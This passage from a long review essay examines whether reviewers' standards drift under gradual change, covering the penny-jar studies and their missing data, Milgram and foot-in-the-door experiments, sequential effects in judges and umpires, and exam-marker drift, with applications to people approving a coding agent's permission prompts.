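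A flat fee gives approvers no financial reason to approve estimates or to judge them correctly, and some may have accepted estimates just to be agreeable. Study 4 addressed this by paying approvers for accuracy. Approvals fell to 19% in the gradual group and 3% in the other group. The published test overstates the strength of this result because it treats 390 verdicts from 65 people as independent. With one score per person, the groups still differ by about 2.7 standard errors, based on the paper's figures. If the data were sound, this would be the best evidence in the paper, because approvers could gain nothing by approving an estimate they thought was false. Even so, the gradual group rejected about four out of five of the inflated estimates.

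Gino and Bazerman concluded that approvers partly fail to notice a gradual decline, and compared this with research on slow visual changes that people miss. Study 3 provided two further pieces of evidence. The gradual group took 5.6 seconds over each decision, and the abrupt group took 7.4. Participants also completed word fragments such as "F R _ _ _", which could become "fraud" or "fruit", and the abrupt group produced more words connected with wrongdoing (1.34 on average, against 0.96). Both results are consistent with the gradual group not noticing the decline, but equally consistent with the jump making the abrupt group suspicious. The shorter decision times could also mean that some people in the gradual group had stopped looking carefully.

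A more serious problem with the comparison affects all four studies. The abrupt group saw ten pictures of a $10 jar with the correct amount underneath, while the gradual group saw only one. Nobody told the abrupt group that the amounts were correct, but ten pictures are still good training in what $10 in pennies looks like. That group may have rejected $14 more often because it had become better at judging jars, which would be a difference in sensitivity and not in the standard. In Study 2, the abrupt group's estimates were less scattered as well as closer to $10, which is consistent with this explanation. None of the studies included a third group that judged only the $14 estimates.

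### What is known about the data

In the February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, Bazerman described the failed replication as a repeat of "a representative study" from the paper, without naming the study or giving the sample size or approval rates. How much the failure shows depends on the sample size. The effect in Study 1 was large, at about 0.86 standard deviations. A repeat with 76 people would detect an effect of that size about 96% of the time, but one a third as large only about a quarter of the time. Unless the replication was very small, then, it is strong evidence against an effect as large as the published one and may be weak evidence against a modest one.

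This replication is easy to confuse with another that Bazerman worked on, which did not involve penny jars or gradual change. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) repeated a study from a different paper, by Gino, Shu and Bazerman (2010), on whether observers judge the ethics of a decision by its outcome. The main preregistered analysis in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce the original finding. Bazerman has also disowned the 2010 paper, in a separate statement on Many Co-Authors.

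Reanalysis can't settle the matter, because the data are missing. The organizers of Many Co-Authors asked all 143 of Gino's co-authors about the data behind their joint papers and posted the answers without vetting them. According to the answers for the penny-jar paper, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. A blog post, *It’s worse than you might think* (2023), quotes a news report about a team that sought the original data for a 2019 meta-analysis of dishonesty research. The team said it was told that the data were unavailable for ten papers with Gino as first author.

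In a series of Data Colada posts that began in 2023 with *Clusterfake*, three behavioral scientists argued that someone had tampered with the data in four studies from other papers by Gino. Gino has denied falsifying data. The penny-jar studies were not among the four, and outsiders can't make the same checks on them because the raw data are missing, which is not itself evidence of fabrication. In the printed paper, the main test of approvals in Study 2 uses 200 verdicts, but 74 people giving two verdicts each makes 148. This inconsistency could be an ordinary slip, and the difference between the groups would remain significant after correcting it.

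### How reliable is research on dishonesty?

There were reasons to be cautious about a result like this one even before the replication failed. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, collected 286 test statistics from 99 articles. Many of them fell just past the threshold for statistical significance, a sign that researchers or journals had left out results that missed it. Bartoš modeled the distribution of the significant results and estimated that 38% of exact repeats would succeed, with a plausible range of 26% to 49%. About 69% of the published tests were significant, but under the model, only about 8% of all the tests researchers ran would have been.

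These figures describe the literature as a whole, not any particular paper. The articles all used at least one of four common tasks, such as reporting the result of a private die roll or coin flip, and the penny jar is not one of them. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 55% of 274 claims published between 2009 and 2018 replicated. The success rate for whole papers was 49%. Bartoš's 38% is a prediction and these are outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that dishonesty research may be less reliable than neighboring fields.

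Some well-known findings about how to keep people honest have also failed to replicate. Shu, Mazar and colleagues, including Gino and Bazerman, reported in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports* (2012) that people are more truthful if they sign a form before filling it in. A replication failed in 2020, and the paper has since been retracted. Several laboratories also used a shared protocol to test whether reminding people of moral rules before they had a chance to cheat would keep them honest. The reminder had no observable effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*.

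### Small steps in people's own misconduct

Other researchers have compared gradual and abrupt changes in people's own behavior. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports four studies in which David Welsh and colleagues found that people behaved worse when the temptation grew gradually. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of them, in which 73 students solved mathematics problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. A hidden code let the researchers match each student's answers with the score they claimed.

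One group could take $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. Another earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 an answer in the third. For a third, gradual group, the rate rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50. The gradual group cheated at twice the rate of the others. An early opportunity to cheat can't explain this, because the students on $2.50 throughout had one too. Welsh and colleagues attribute the difference to moral disengagement, in which people find excuses for a small offense and keep using them as the offenses grow. But the sample was small, with 73 students in three groups. Also, only the payment for a lie rose gradually, while the lie itself (claiming an answer that was wrong) stayed the same.

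*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports results consistent with those of Welsh and colleagues. In its experiments, gradual change made people more likely to slip into continuous cheating, and moral disengagement again helped explain why.

The bribery experiments that PsyPost described found the opposite, with more bribes after a sudden opportunity. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports that the payoffs were the same on the sudden and gradual routes, and that differences in how people evaluated the acts did not explain the result. Köbis and colleagues made their data and materials public, so other researchers can check this result in a way they can't check the penny-jar studies.

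Both sets of findings may be right, because Welsh and colleagues raised the reward in steps, while Köbis and colleagues raised the seriousness of the act and held the reward constant. If so, small steps do not have one general effect on misconduct. Neither set of findings transfers easily to reviewers. A person who cheats or pays a bribe gains from it and has to live with having done it, while a reviewer on a flat fee gains nothing from someone else's exaggeration. A reviewer may want to defend their earlier approvals, but these experiments did not measure that.

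### The evidence that remains for approvers

One other study did test people whose job is to check. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) gave auditors cases in which executives decided how to report earnings, with or without a slippery slope leading up to the decision. The slope did not affect the auditors' judgments, but they saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a negative tone.

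This is evidence against the prediction that Gino and Bazerman illustrated with their imagined auditor, but the test was mild. The slope apparently consisted of one minor breach of the rules, whereas the penny-jar series had ten small increases. The auditors were also assessing the risk that someone else had committed fraud, rather than approving each step themselves before seeing the next.

Therefore, no dependable experiment has shown that approvers accept more after small steps than after a jump, and none has ruled out a modest effect. Study 4 would be the best one to repeat because it paid people to be right. A useful repeat would need several hundred participants, an additional group that saw only the $14 estimates, and published verdicts from all 16 rounds.

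## Graduated requests: the foot-in-the-door effect and Milgram's shock series

Psychologists have run far more experiments on people who receive requests than on people who approve items. In the foot-in-the-door technique, someone asks for a small favor and later for a larger one. Researchers compare people who received both requests with people who received only the large one, a kind of control group that the penny-jar experiments lacked. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments used a much longer series, in which an experimenter told people to give as many as 30 electric shocks, each slightly stronger than the last.

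A person can do something without thinking it acceptable, so compliance in these experiments does not by itself prove that small steps bring people to accept what they would otherwise refuse, though writers often cite both lines of research as proof of this.

### Soap questions and lawn signs

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported the original foot-in-the-door experiments in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In one, a caller from a supposed consumer group asked women in Palo Alto, California, to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list all their household products. The same caller had asked some of the women for a much smaller favor three days earlier. In the other experiment, a visitor asked householders to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign in front of their homes. A different visitor had asked most of them about two weeks before to sign a petition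 or display a tiny sign.

| Large request | Earlier contact | People | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visit | Answered eight questions about household products | 36 | 53% |
| Home visit | Agreed to answer questions, but the caller never asked them | 36 | 33% |
| Home visit | Heard about the group, with no request | 36 | 28% |
| Home visit | None | 36 | 22% |
| Lawn sign | Request to display a small safe-driving sign | 25 | 76% |
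| Lawn sign | Request to sign a safe-driving petition | 23 | 48% |
| Lawn sign | Request to display a small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 21 | 48% |
| Lawn sign | Request to sign a petition on keeping California beautiful | 19 | 47% |
| Lawn sign | None | 24 | 17% |

The lawn-sign percentages include people who had refused the small request, as Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out. This makes the comparison fairer, because dropping the refusers would have left Freedman and Fraser with people who were more agreeable than the control group to begin with.

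Psychologists have offered several explanations. One is that people may find it harder to turn down a requester they have already dealt with. If so, merely hearing about the consumer group should have made people more likely to agree, and the advantage should have disappeared when a different person made the second request. But hearing about the group made almost no difference (28% against 22%, a gap of two people), and the lawn-sign requests worked even though a stranger made the second one.

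Freedman and Fraser preferred an explanation that later researchers called self-perception. People learn what they are like partly from what they do, so someone who has signed a petition may come to see themselves as a person who supports good causes. That would explain why signing a petition about California's beauty made people more willing to accept a sign about driving. It also implies that the effect should last for some time and that a reward for the first favor should weaken it, because people can then attribute their agreement to the reward. But most people grant some requests and refuse others on an ordinary day, and it isn't obvious why one more tiny favor should change how they see themselves.

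Others explain the effect by a wish to be consistent, which predicts a larger effect among people who care more about consistency. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) cites earlier work that found this. It also examines cases in which a first request makes people less likely to grant the second.

### A small effect on average

Later studies found a much smaller foot-in-the-door effect than Freedman and Fraser had. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the results of the first 15 years of research and concluded that the effect was real but small. Nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite effect.

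Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon reached a similar conclusion a year later in *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies*. Even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one was only 0.17. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that about 58.5% agreed after a small request and 41.5% without one. The best result in the lawn-sign experiment was 76% against 17%, a correlation of about 0.59.

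The foot-in-the-door technique worked only for requests with a prosocial purpose, such as supporting a charity. How well it worked depended on whether the first request came with an incentive, which is consistent with self-perception theory, but not on the delay between requests. Guadagno and colleagues, however, cite other work in which too short a delay made people resist and weakened the effect.

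In a 1999 review, Jerry Burger argued that a first request sets off several processes, some of which work against the requester. For example, it tends to help if people actually do the small favor, but a second request from the same requester straight after the first can backfire. If Burger is right, how much a small request increases later compliance depends on details like these, so it makes little sense to look for a general figure.

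### Thirty switches

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale. Each man became the "teacher" and read word pairs to a "learner", an accomplice strapped into a chair in the next room. At each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next switch on a shock generator. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", though the learner received no shocks.

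When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four standard prods, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." The session stopped early only if the teacher still refused after the fourth prod.

Fourteen Yale students who read a description of the procedure predicted that about 1% of people would reach 450 volts. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) did. The learner first protested at the 300-volt shock, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again after 315 volts and was then silent.

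The pattern of refusals shows what the steps did and didn't do. This table follows from Milgram's counts of where each man stopped.

| Shock ordered | Men who reached this point | Men who refused it | Share who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 300 volts | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 315 volts | 40 | 5 | 13% |
| 330 volts | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| 345 volts | 31 | 2 | 6% |
| 360 volts | 29 | 1 | 3% |
| 375 volts | 28 | 1 | 4% |
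| 390 volts | 27 | 1 | 4% |
| 405 to 450 volts | 26 | 0 | 0% |

Participants gave all 800 shocks that the experimenter ordered up to and including 300 volts. Nine of the 14 refusals came at the next two switches, right after the learner pounded on the wall. The step from 300 to 315 volts was the same size as all the others, so the difference was in the learner's behavior.

A moving reference point would explain the first 20 switches but not the sudden refusals after them. It also doesn't fit how the men behaved. Milgram had them announce the voltage before each shock to keep reminding them of the increase, so they can hardly have missed it. Afterwards, they rated the painfulness of the last few shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Many sweated, trembled or stuttered as they went on.

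These look like signs of people who thought giving 450 volts was wrong and did it anyway, rather than people who had come to regard it as acceptable. In the terms of signal detection theory, they detected the fault and showed it physically, but they didn't act on it. Graves's "Go" vote after the shuttle's foam loss was a similar case.

Milgram reported that nearly all of the men believed the shocks were real, but The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram’s shocking obedience experiments* mentions evidence that some participants were skeptical and that the procedure was not properly standardized. Anyone who suspected a trick had less reason to stop at any voltage.

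### Did the small steps matter?

In 1981, Stephen Gilbert argued that the gradual series was an important cause of the obedience. The first shock was almost harmless, and each later one was only slightly worse than the one before, so the teacher had no natural point at which to refuse. A man who stopped at 195 volts would have to explain, at least to himself, why 180 had been all right. Psychologists have called this "multiple foot-in-the-door" because agreeing to each shock prepares the teacher to agree to the next, slightly larger one.

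Milgram's results can't show whether Gilbert was right, because almost all of Milgram's variations used the same rising series. To find out, researchers have to order some people to give a strong shock straight away, as Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb did in *One Serious Shock Versus Gradated Series of Shocks* (2016). They compared a single strong shock with a rising series, using a shortened procedure that ends at the tenth switch, 150 volts, to spare participants the worst of the stress.

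The test did not support Gilbert's explanation. A year later, Grzyb and Dolinski cited it in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (2017) when they wrote that no one had yet demonstrated the multiple foot-in-the-door explanation empirically. They reported two more studies of the question in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (2020), and by 2025 they attributed obedience mainly to other causes.

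If people will give a strong shock on the first order, small steps aren't needed to explain why they give one on the tenth. That is a serious problem for the popular account of Milgram's experiments, but the steps may still have an effect. Experiments of this kind are small and could miss it. With 40 people in each group, a true fall from 90% compliance to 70% would reach statistical significance only about 60% of the time.

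The comparison is also slightly biased against Gilbert's explanation, because people in the series have ten chances to refuse, while people who receive a single order have one. The small steps could therefore increase compliance somewhat even if both groups comply at the same rate. Nobody has tested a jump straight to 450 volts, where Gilbert's explanation seems most plausible and the ethical objections are greatest.

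### Refusals came when the learner asked to stop

In other versions of the experiment, the learner complained aloud and first asked to be let out at 150 volts. Dominic Packer analyzed eight of these versions in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008) and found that people were most likely to refuse at that point. Versions with less obedience overall had more refusals at 150 volts, but not at any other level. The learner's increasingly desperate cries of pain were not linked to disobedience in this way.

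At 150 volts, people seem to have been responding to the learner's request rather than to the voltage itself, perhaps because the request made them consider for the first time whether he still had a say in what happened to him. In the 1963 version, where the learner was still silent at that point, all 40 men continued past 150 volts.

Packer's result counts against the idea that a gradual series keeps people complying regardless of what else happens. But it fits part of Gilbert's argument. If small steps are dangerous because they offer no natural place to stop, people should refuse when something else provides one, and many participants did refuse at such a point.

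Participants who continued past 150 volts seldom stopped later. Burger (2009) notes in *Replicating Milgram* that 79% of them went on to the end. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, 82.5% of Milgram's participants continued past 150 volts, compared with 70% in Burger's replication. Of the 40 participants in Milgram's version, seven had refused by 150 volts and only seven more refused at any of the 20 later switches. Momentum could explain this, but so could selection, because the people most willing to defy the experimenter had already left.

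### The cost of saying no

A teacher who wanted to stop had to defy a scientist sitting in the same room and keep refusing through four prods. Milgram thought this mattered, and he described participants who dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off to the experimenter's face.

*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports an analysis in which Raphaël Künstler sorted Milgram's conditions by whether stopping required a clash with the experimenter. An average of about 55% of participants completed the series when it did, compared with about 11% when it didn't. This gap is much larger than any that researchers have found for small steps. However, the conditions also differed in other ways, and Künstler sorted them decades after the results were known.

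When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants continued to the end of the shock series. Some secretly disobeyed, giving weaker shocks than he had ordered while assuring him that they were following instructions. More recently, Dolinski and Grzyb tested 160 people in four conditions. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that obedience rose when the experimenter was physically close and fell when the learner was close.

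*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled data from 21 of Milgram's conditions. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% went to the maximum voltage. Eight factors affected the result, including the experimenter's distance from the teacher. The most powerful, according to The Conversation, was whether the experimenter directed the teacher to keep raising the voltage. When teachers could choose the level themselves, very few reached the maximum. They had the same 30 switches and could have gone up in the same small steps, so the steps alone were not enough to bring most people to the maximum.

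Besides fear of confrontation, another rival to Gilbert's explanation is Milgram's own theory. He thought that people under an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible. When participants later divided the responsibility, those who had defied the experimenter blamed themselves most. Those who had obeyed to the end blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves, which is weak support for the theory.

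Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue instead that participants were "engaged followers" who believed in the scientific purpose of the study. One of their best arguments is that participants always refused after the fourth prod, the only outright order, but usually continued after polite appeals to the needs of the experiment. But Grzyb and Dolinski point out that the fourth prod also contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked.

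Grzyb, Dolinski and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Doubting the power of prestige*. They presented the task to some people as science and to others as marketing research, and ran it both inside and outside a university. Neither change significantly affected obedience, which is hard to explain if people obey because they believe in science.

Obedience also remained high in the standard condition of the other 2025 experiment, where 36 of 40 people (90%) pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts. This figure isn't comparable with Burger's 70%, because Grzyb and Dolinski left out the learner's demand to be released, which is what makes people stop.

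They asked another 40 people to spend about eight minutes teaching the learner the answers before testing him. Of these, 31 (77.5%) went to 150 volts. The difference could be due to chance, but the experimenter had to prod this group significantly more often. Grzyb and Dolinski think that people who only check answers feel less responsible for the person who gives them. If this is right, it is a little worrying for reviewers, who also check work they had no part in.

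### What carries over to a reviewer at a screen

Refusing is much easier for a programmer who answers permission prompts than it was for Milgram's participants. The programmer is in charge, has nobody to offend and can refuse with one click. Refusing is still inconvenient, because the work stops and the programmer may have to explain what to do instead. If Künstler's comparison is a fair guide, most of the obedience in Milgram's laboratory would disappear under these conditions.

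Milgram's results are a better guide to reviewers who have to refuse a person, as Thiokol's managers would have had to do on the night before the Challenger launch. The pressure not to refuse someone can lead to a bad approval even when standards haven't drifted. It calls for a different remedy, perhaps a way to object without a public clash instead of a reminder of the original rules.

The foot-in-the-door experiments don't transfer well either. They concern favors for good causes, and approving `npm test` is not a favor. An agent's requests also come from the same source within seconds or minutes of each other, which is close to the arrangement Burger thought could backfire. Self-perception might still have some effect if a user who has approved fifty commands begins to think of themselves as someone who trusts the agent. But these experiments give no reason to expect more than a small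 effect, and they measured responses to one or two requests, not hundreds.

The importance of a natural stopping point does seem to carry over. When Milgram's participants refused, it was usually after the learner pounded on the wall or asked to be let out, and almost never when the only change was another 15 volts. In a series of permission prompts, the move from deleting a local branch to deleting a remote one may look like a small change in a line of text, with no protest from anyone. A reviewer could approve it for the same reason that all 40 men in the 1963 version went past 150 volts.

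The parallel is imperfect, because Milgram's subjects were following orders, and people who could choose the voltage mostly kept it low. But it would be easy to test on reviewers. Two groups could review the same gradual series of commands, and one group could get a plain warning at the first command that went beyond the original request. If the warning produced a cluster of refusals like the one at 150 volts, that would mean the reviewers still had their standard and had only lacked an occasion to apply it.

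## Judges, exam markers and graders of AI output

Most of the experiments so far had people do an unfamiliar task once. Judges and exam markers review items for a living, and their records are large enough for researchers to see how one verdict affects the next and whether standards change over hours, days or years.

Sequential dependence is the influence of earlier items or verdicts on the current judgment, and it takes two opposite forms. In assimilation, the current judgment shifts towards the previous one, so a borderline essay gets a lower mark after a poor essay than after a good one. In a contrast effect, the current judgment shifts away from the previous one, so the same essay gets a higher mark after the poor essay.

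Suppose that each item in a series is slightly worse than the last. A reviewer's standard can drift with the material only through assimilation, in which each judgment is pulled toward the previous one. Approving one item then makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next, so a run of approvals sustains itself, and each item seems closer to the milder one before it. Under contrast, an approval makes the reviewer more likely to reject the next item, which tends to break the run, and each item looks worse than it is because its difference from the last is exaggerated.

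### Verdicts that push the next one away

In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that in all three jobs they studied, approving one case made people less likely to approve the next, whatever its merits.

The largest legal dataset in one study covers 150,357 decisions by 357 US asylum judges. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges hear them in the order they were filed. The judges granted asylum in 29% of cases. They were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant it if they had granted the previous case than if they had denied it. The gap grew to 3.3 points when both cases came on the same day and were of the same legal type, and the judge neither granted nor denied nearly all cases of that kind. After two grants in a row, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant the next case than after two denials.

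The second group, bank loan officers in India, reviewed real past applications in random order as part of an experiment. Because the experimenters knew which loans had performed well, they could identify mistakes. The officers approved 78% of the good loans and 62% of the bad ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5. When their pay didn't depend on accuracy, the verdict on the previous application changed up to 9% of decisions among officers with moderate approval rates. Paying for accuracy reduced the effect.

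The third group was baseball umpires, who judge whether a pitch passed through the strike zone. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one, even for pitches in the same place. Near the edge of the zone, where the right call is less obvious, the effect more than doubled.

Chen and colleagues attribute these results to the gambler's fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how often streaks happen by chance. A judge who has just granted asylum expects the next applicant to be less deserving, and this expectation can change the decision in a close case. A personal quota explains the pattern less well, because the order of recent decisions mattered even when the number of approvals among them was the same. Umpires also reacted to calls that had been obvious and correct, so they were not only making up for doubtful ones.

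A contrast effect, in which a strong application makes the next one look weak, is harder to rule out. In the asylum and loan data, the quality of the previous case made no further difference once Chen and colleagues controlled for the decision on it, which favors the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. But their measures of quality were imperfect, and they accept that contrast could still be responsible.

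These findings may not apply to someone who approves almost everything. Judges who granted or denied nearly every application of a given kind showed little or no tendency to alternate. A programmer who approves 97% of an agent's permission prompts resembles those judges more than the ones who showed the 3.3-point effect.

Essay marking provides clearer examples of contrast between the items themselves. Meadows and Billington's review of marking research describes an experiment by Hales and Tokar in which student teachers gave two average essays lower marks after five good essays than after five poor ones. Hughes and colleagues later found that warning markers about the effect did not remove it, and nor, in another study, did giving them model essays to refer to.

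A marker who has just read five poor essays may expect less of the sixth and so mark it more generously. The marks then show contrast because the marker's standard has shifted towards the poor essays, which is assimilation. If the essays in a pile gradually got worse, the marker might keep lowering the standard, much like the reviewer with a moving reference point. Experiments that present a block of poor essays followed by an average one can't show how far the standard would fall.

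### A pull towards the last image

The best evidence of assimilation among professional reviewers comes from an experiment on reading medical images. Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, tested 13 radiologists on artificial shapes that stood in for tumors. On each trial, a shape appeared over part of a mammogram for half a second, and the radiologist then adjusted a second shape to match the one they had seen.

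On average, their answers lay 13% of the way from the correct shape towards the previous one. The shape before that also had some influence, so the effect lasted up to about ten seconds. It occurred only when successive shapes were similar and appeared fairly close together. Eleven students without medical training showed an effect of about the same size, so expertise seems to have offered little protection.

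Because the pull occurs only between similar shapes, an item slightly worse than the last would look milder than it is, while a much worse one would not. However, a pull of 13% is far too weak to keep a reviewer accepting worse items indefinitely. In the earlier example, a reviewer has a fixed limit of 10 and each proposal goes 1.5 further than the last. With this pull, the reviewer would see the seventh proposal, at 10.5, as about 10.3 and still reject it. Their perception would lag behind the actual value by a fraction of one step, and the gap would not grow with later proposals.

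The task also differed from a radiologist's work. The participants reproduced shapes instead of deciding whether a patient needed further tests, and they saw each image more briefly than they would in a clinic. Longer viewing may reverse the effect. Manassi and colleagues cite experiments that found a contrast effect, in which people who had been looking at images of fatty breast tissue judged an intermediate image to be denser than it was.

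### The parole judges and the order of cases

Standards could also change over a whole sitting. The best-known evidence comes from a study of Israeli parole hearings, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). Two food breaks divided the judges' day into three sessions. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, then returned to about 65% after a break. A possible explanation is that tired judges take the easier option of leaving the prisoner in prison.

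That explanation works only if the cases late in a session were as strong as the early ones. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed lawyers, a parole judge, and prison and court staff, and learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their data, these prisoners won parole 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners who had lawyers. A session could therefore end with more refusals even if the judges never tired.

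The lack of lawyers can't explain the whole decline, though. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one had none, these rates would produce a fall from 35% to 15%, much less than the original study reported. Glöckner suggested in 2016 that judges may also plan their sessions to last a certain time. If granting parole takes longer than refusing it, and judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be refusals.

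Two of the original researchers revisited the question with new data from the same setting. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analyzed 804 rulings and found a weaker decline, from about 60% to about 30%. They argue that neither lawyers nor planned session lengths explain the decline. They also report that officials said the prison service ordered the cases at random, which is hard to reconcile with the interviews.

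Tiredness may therefore have had some effect, but the original fall to nearly zero is not a reliable measure of it. Meier and colleagues also mention that judges were more likely to grant parole after granting it to the previous prisoner, the opposite of the pattern among asylum judges. This could be assimilation, or similar cases may have come one after another.

Permission prompts may also come in a systematic order, which could produce a similar trend. For example, a coding agent might read files at the start of a task and change them later.

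### How exam boards measure drift

Exam boards face the same difficulty, since a fall in marks could mean the marker has become harsher or the scripts have got worse. Rater drift is a change in a marker's severity or accuracy over days or weeks of marking. The simplest way to detect it is to have people mark the same scripts at different times. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, by Donoghue and Sgammato, examines a version in which markers on a second occasion rescore a set of answers from the first.

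Markers can also score common scripts that already have an agreed mark. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues used this method in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007), a study of an American exam for high-school students. Each essay in that exam normally gets only one rating, so there is no other rating to compare it with. A panel of experienced markers therefore chose benchmark essays and agreed on their marks, and the other markers received copies during the marking period.

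Whoever sets the correct mark should not know what mark the marker gave. In *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017) compared two kinds of check on 567 markers of A-level exams, which students in England usually take at 18. On papers that called for an overall judgment, the typical marker was 2.7 percentage points away from a mark that the principal examiner had set in advance. The difference was 2.0 points when a supervisor set the correct mark after seeing the marker's own. The supervisors had probably moved towards the marks they had seen, so this kind of check would also hide some drift.

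Statisticians can combine many markers' scores in a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each candidate's ability and each marker's severity together. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives a version in which severity can change over time:

P(k) = exp[Σₘ₌₁ᵏ D(θⱼ − βᵣₜ − dₘ)] / Σₗ₌₁ᴷ exp[Σₘ₌₁ˡ D(θⱼ − βᵣₜ − dₘ)]

P(k) is the probability that marker r gives candidate j a score of k at time t, on a scale from 1 to K. The candidate's ability is θⱼ, and βᵣₜ is the marker's severity at that time. dₘ is the difficulty of moving up from score m − 1 to score m, and D is a constant, 1.7. The denominator makes the probabilities of all possible scores add up to 1.

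The formula becomes simpler for two neighboring scores, because most of the terms cancel:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = D(θⱼ − βᵣₜ − dₖ)

Suppose a marker is equally likely to give a script a 3 or a 4. If the marker's severity rises by 0.5, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 fall by 0.85. Of the times the script gets one of those two scores, it would then get the 4 about 30% of the time, down from 50%. When the only scores are "reject" and "accept", severity falls as the reviewer accepts more, while the criterion in signal detection theory rises.

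The model can't separate a marker's harshness from the weakness of a group of candidates unless different markers score some of the same scripts. If all the markers become more lenient together, they must also score some of the same scripts in both the earlier and later periods, or the candidates will appear to have improved. This shared shift most resembles the normalization of deviance, in which a whole organization's standard moves.

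Uto adds the assumption that a marker's severity at each time is normally distributed around its previous value:

βᵣₜ ~ N(βᵣ,ₜ₋₁, σᵣ)

The standard deviation σᵣ is small for a steady marker and large for one who drifts a lot. The equation has no term that returns a marker to their starting severity, so the range of likely severities widens over time. A marker who follows the equation is as likely to become stricter as more lenient.

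### Markers grow harsher as well as more lenient

*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) measured drift in a practical exam for medical students and reviewed earlier studies of such exams, including one by McLaughlin and colleagues and one by Hope and Cameron. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009) repeatedly compared the marks given by markers of a national English test with experts' marks.

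| What people marked | Study | Direction | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same videos of medical students, early or late in a sitting | Yeates and colleagues | harsher | from 19.9 to 18.6, on a scale of 6 to 27 |
| Medical exam, first to last of ten stations | McLaughlin and colleagues | more lenient | 8.8% |
| Medical exam, first to last group of students | Hope and Cameron | harsher | 3.27% |
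| Short writing task, first to fifth check, new markers | *Changes in the severity of marking* | more lenient | half a mark |
| Short writing task, first to fifth check, experienced markers | *Changes in the severity of marking* | more lenient | a quarter of a mark |

The video study gives the best evidence that examiners themselves changed. Some examiners saw a particular video early in the sitting and others saw it late, so both groups judged the same performance. Their scores differed by 1.3 marks, about a third of a standard deviation. But across all the exam scores, including those of the live students, Yeates and colleagues found no general trend over a sitting. They also found no contrast effect, though some of these researchers had found moderate ones in earlier experiments.

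Neither McLaughlin's study nor Hope and Cameron's had such a control, so the students may have changed instead of the examiners. McLaughlin and colleagues found the same rise when they left out the first stations, which counts against a simple warm-up effect, but students could still have improved as the exam went on. Coetzee and Monteiro found no general drift in an exam for nurses, though marks declined over time at one of its 12 stations.

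In the English test, becoming more lenient brought both new and experienced markers closer to the experts' marks. On the short writing task, the new markers had started 0.9 of a mark too low and the experienced ones 0.4 too low. The markers knew which scripts were checks and that they could lose their jobs if they did badly on them, so they may have been less careful with the other scripts.

Individual markers can change more than the average shows. Meadows and Billington describe a study in which Congdon and McQueen followed 16 markers of writing for seven days. Ten of them were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Other studies that Meadows and Billington reviewed found little or no change over a marking period.

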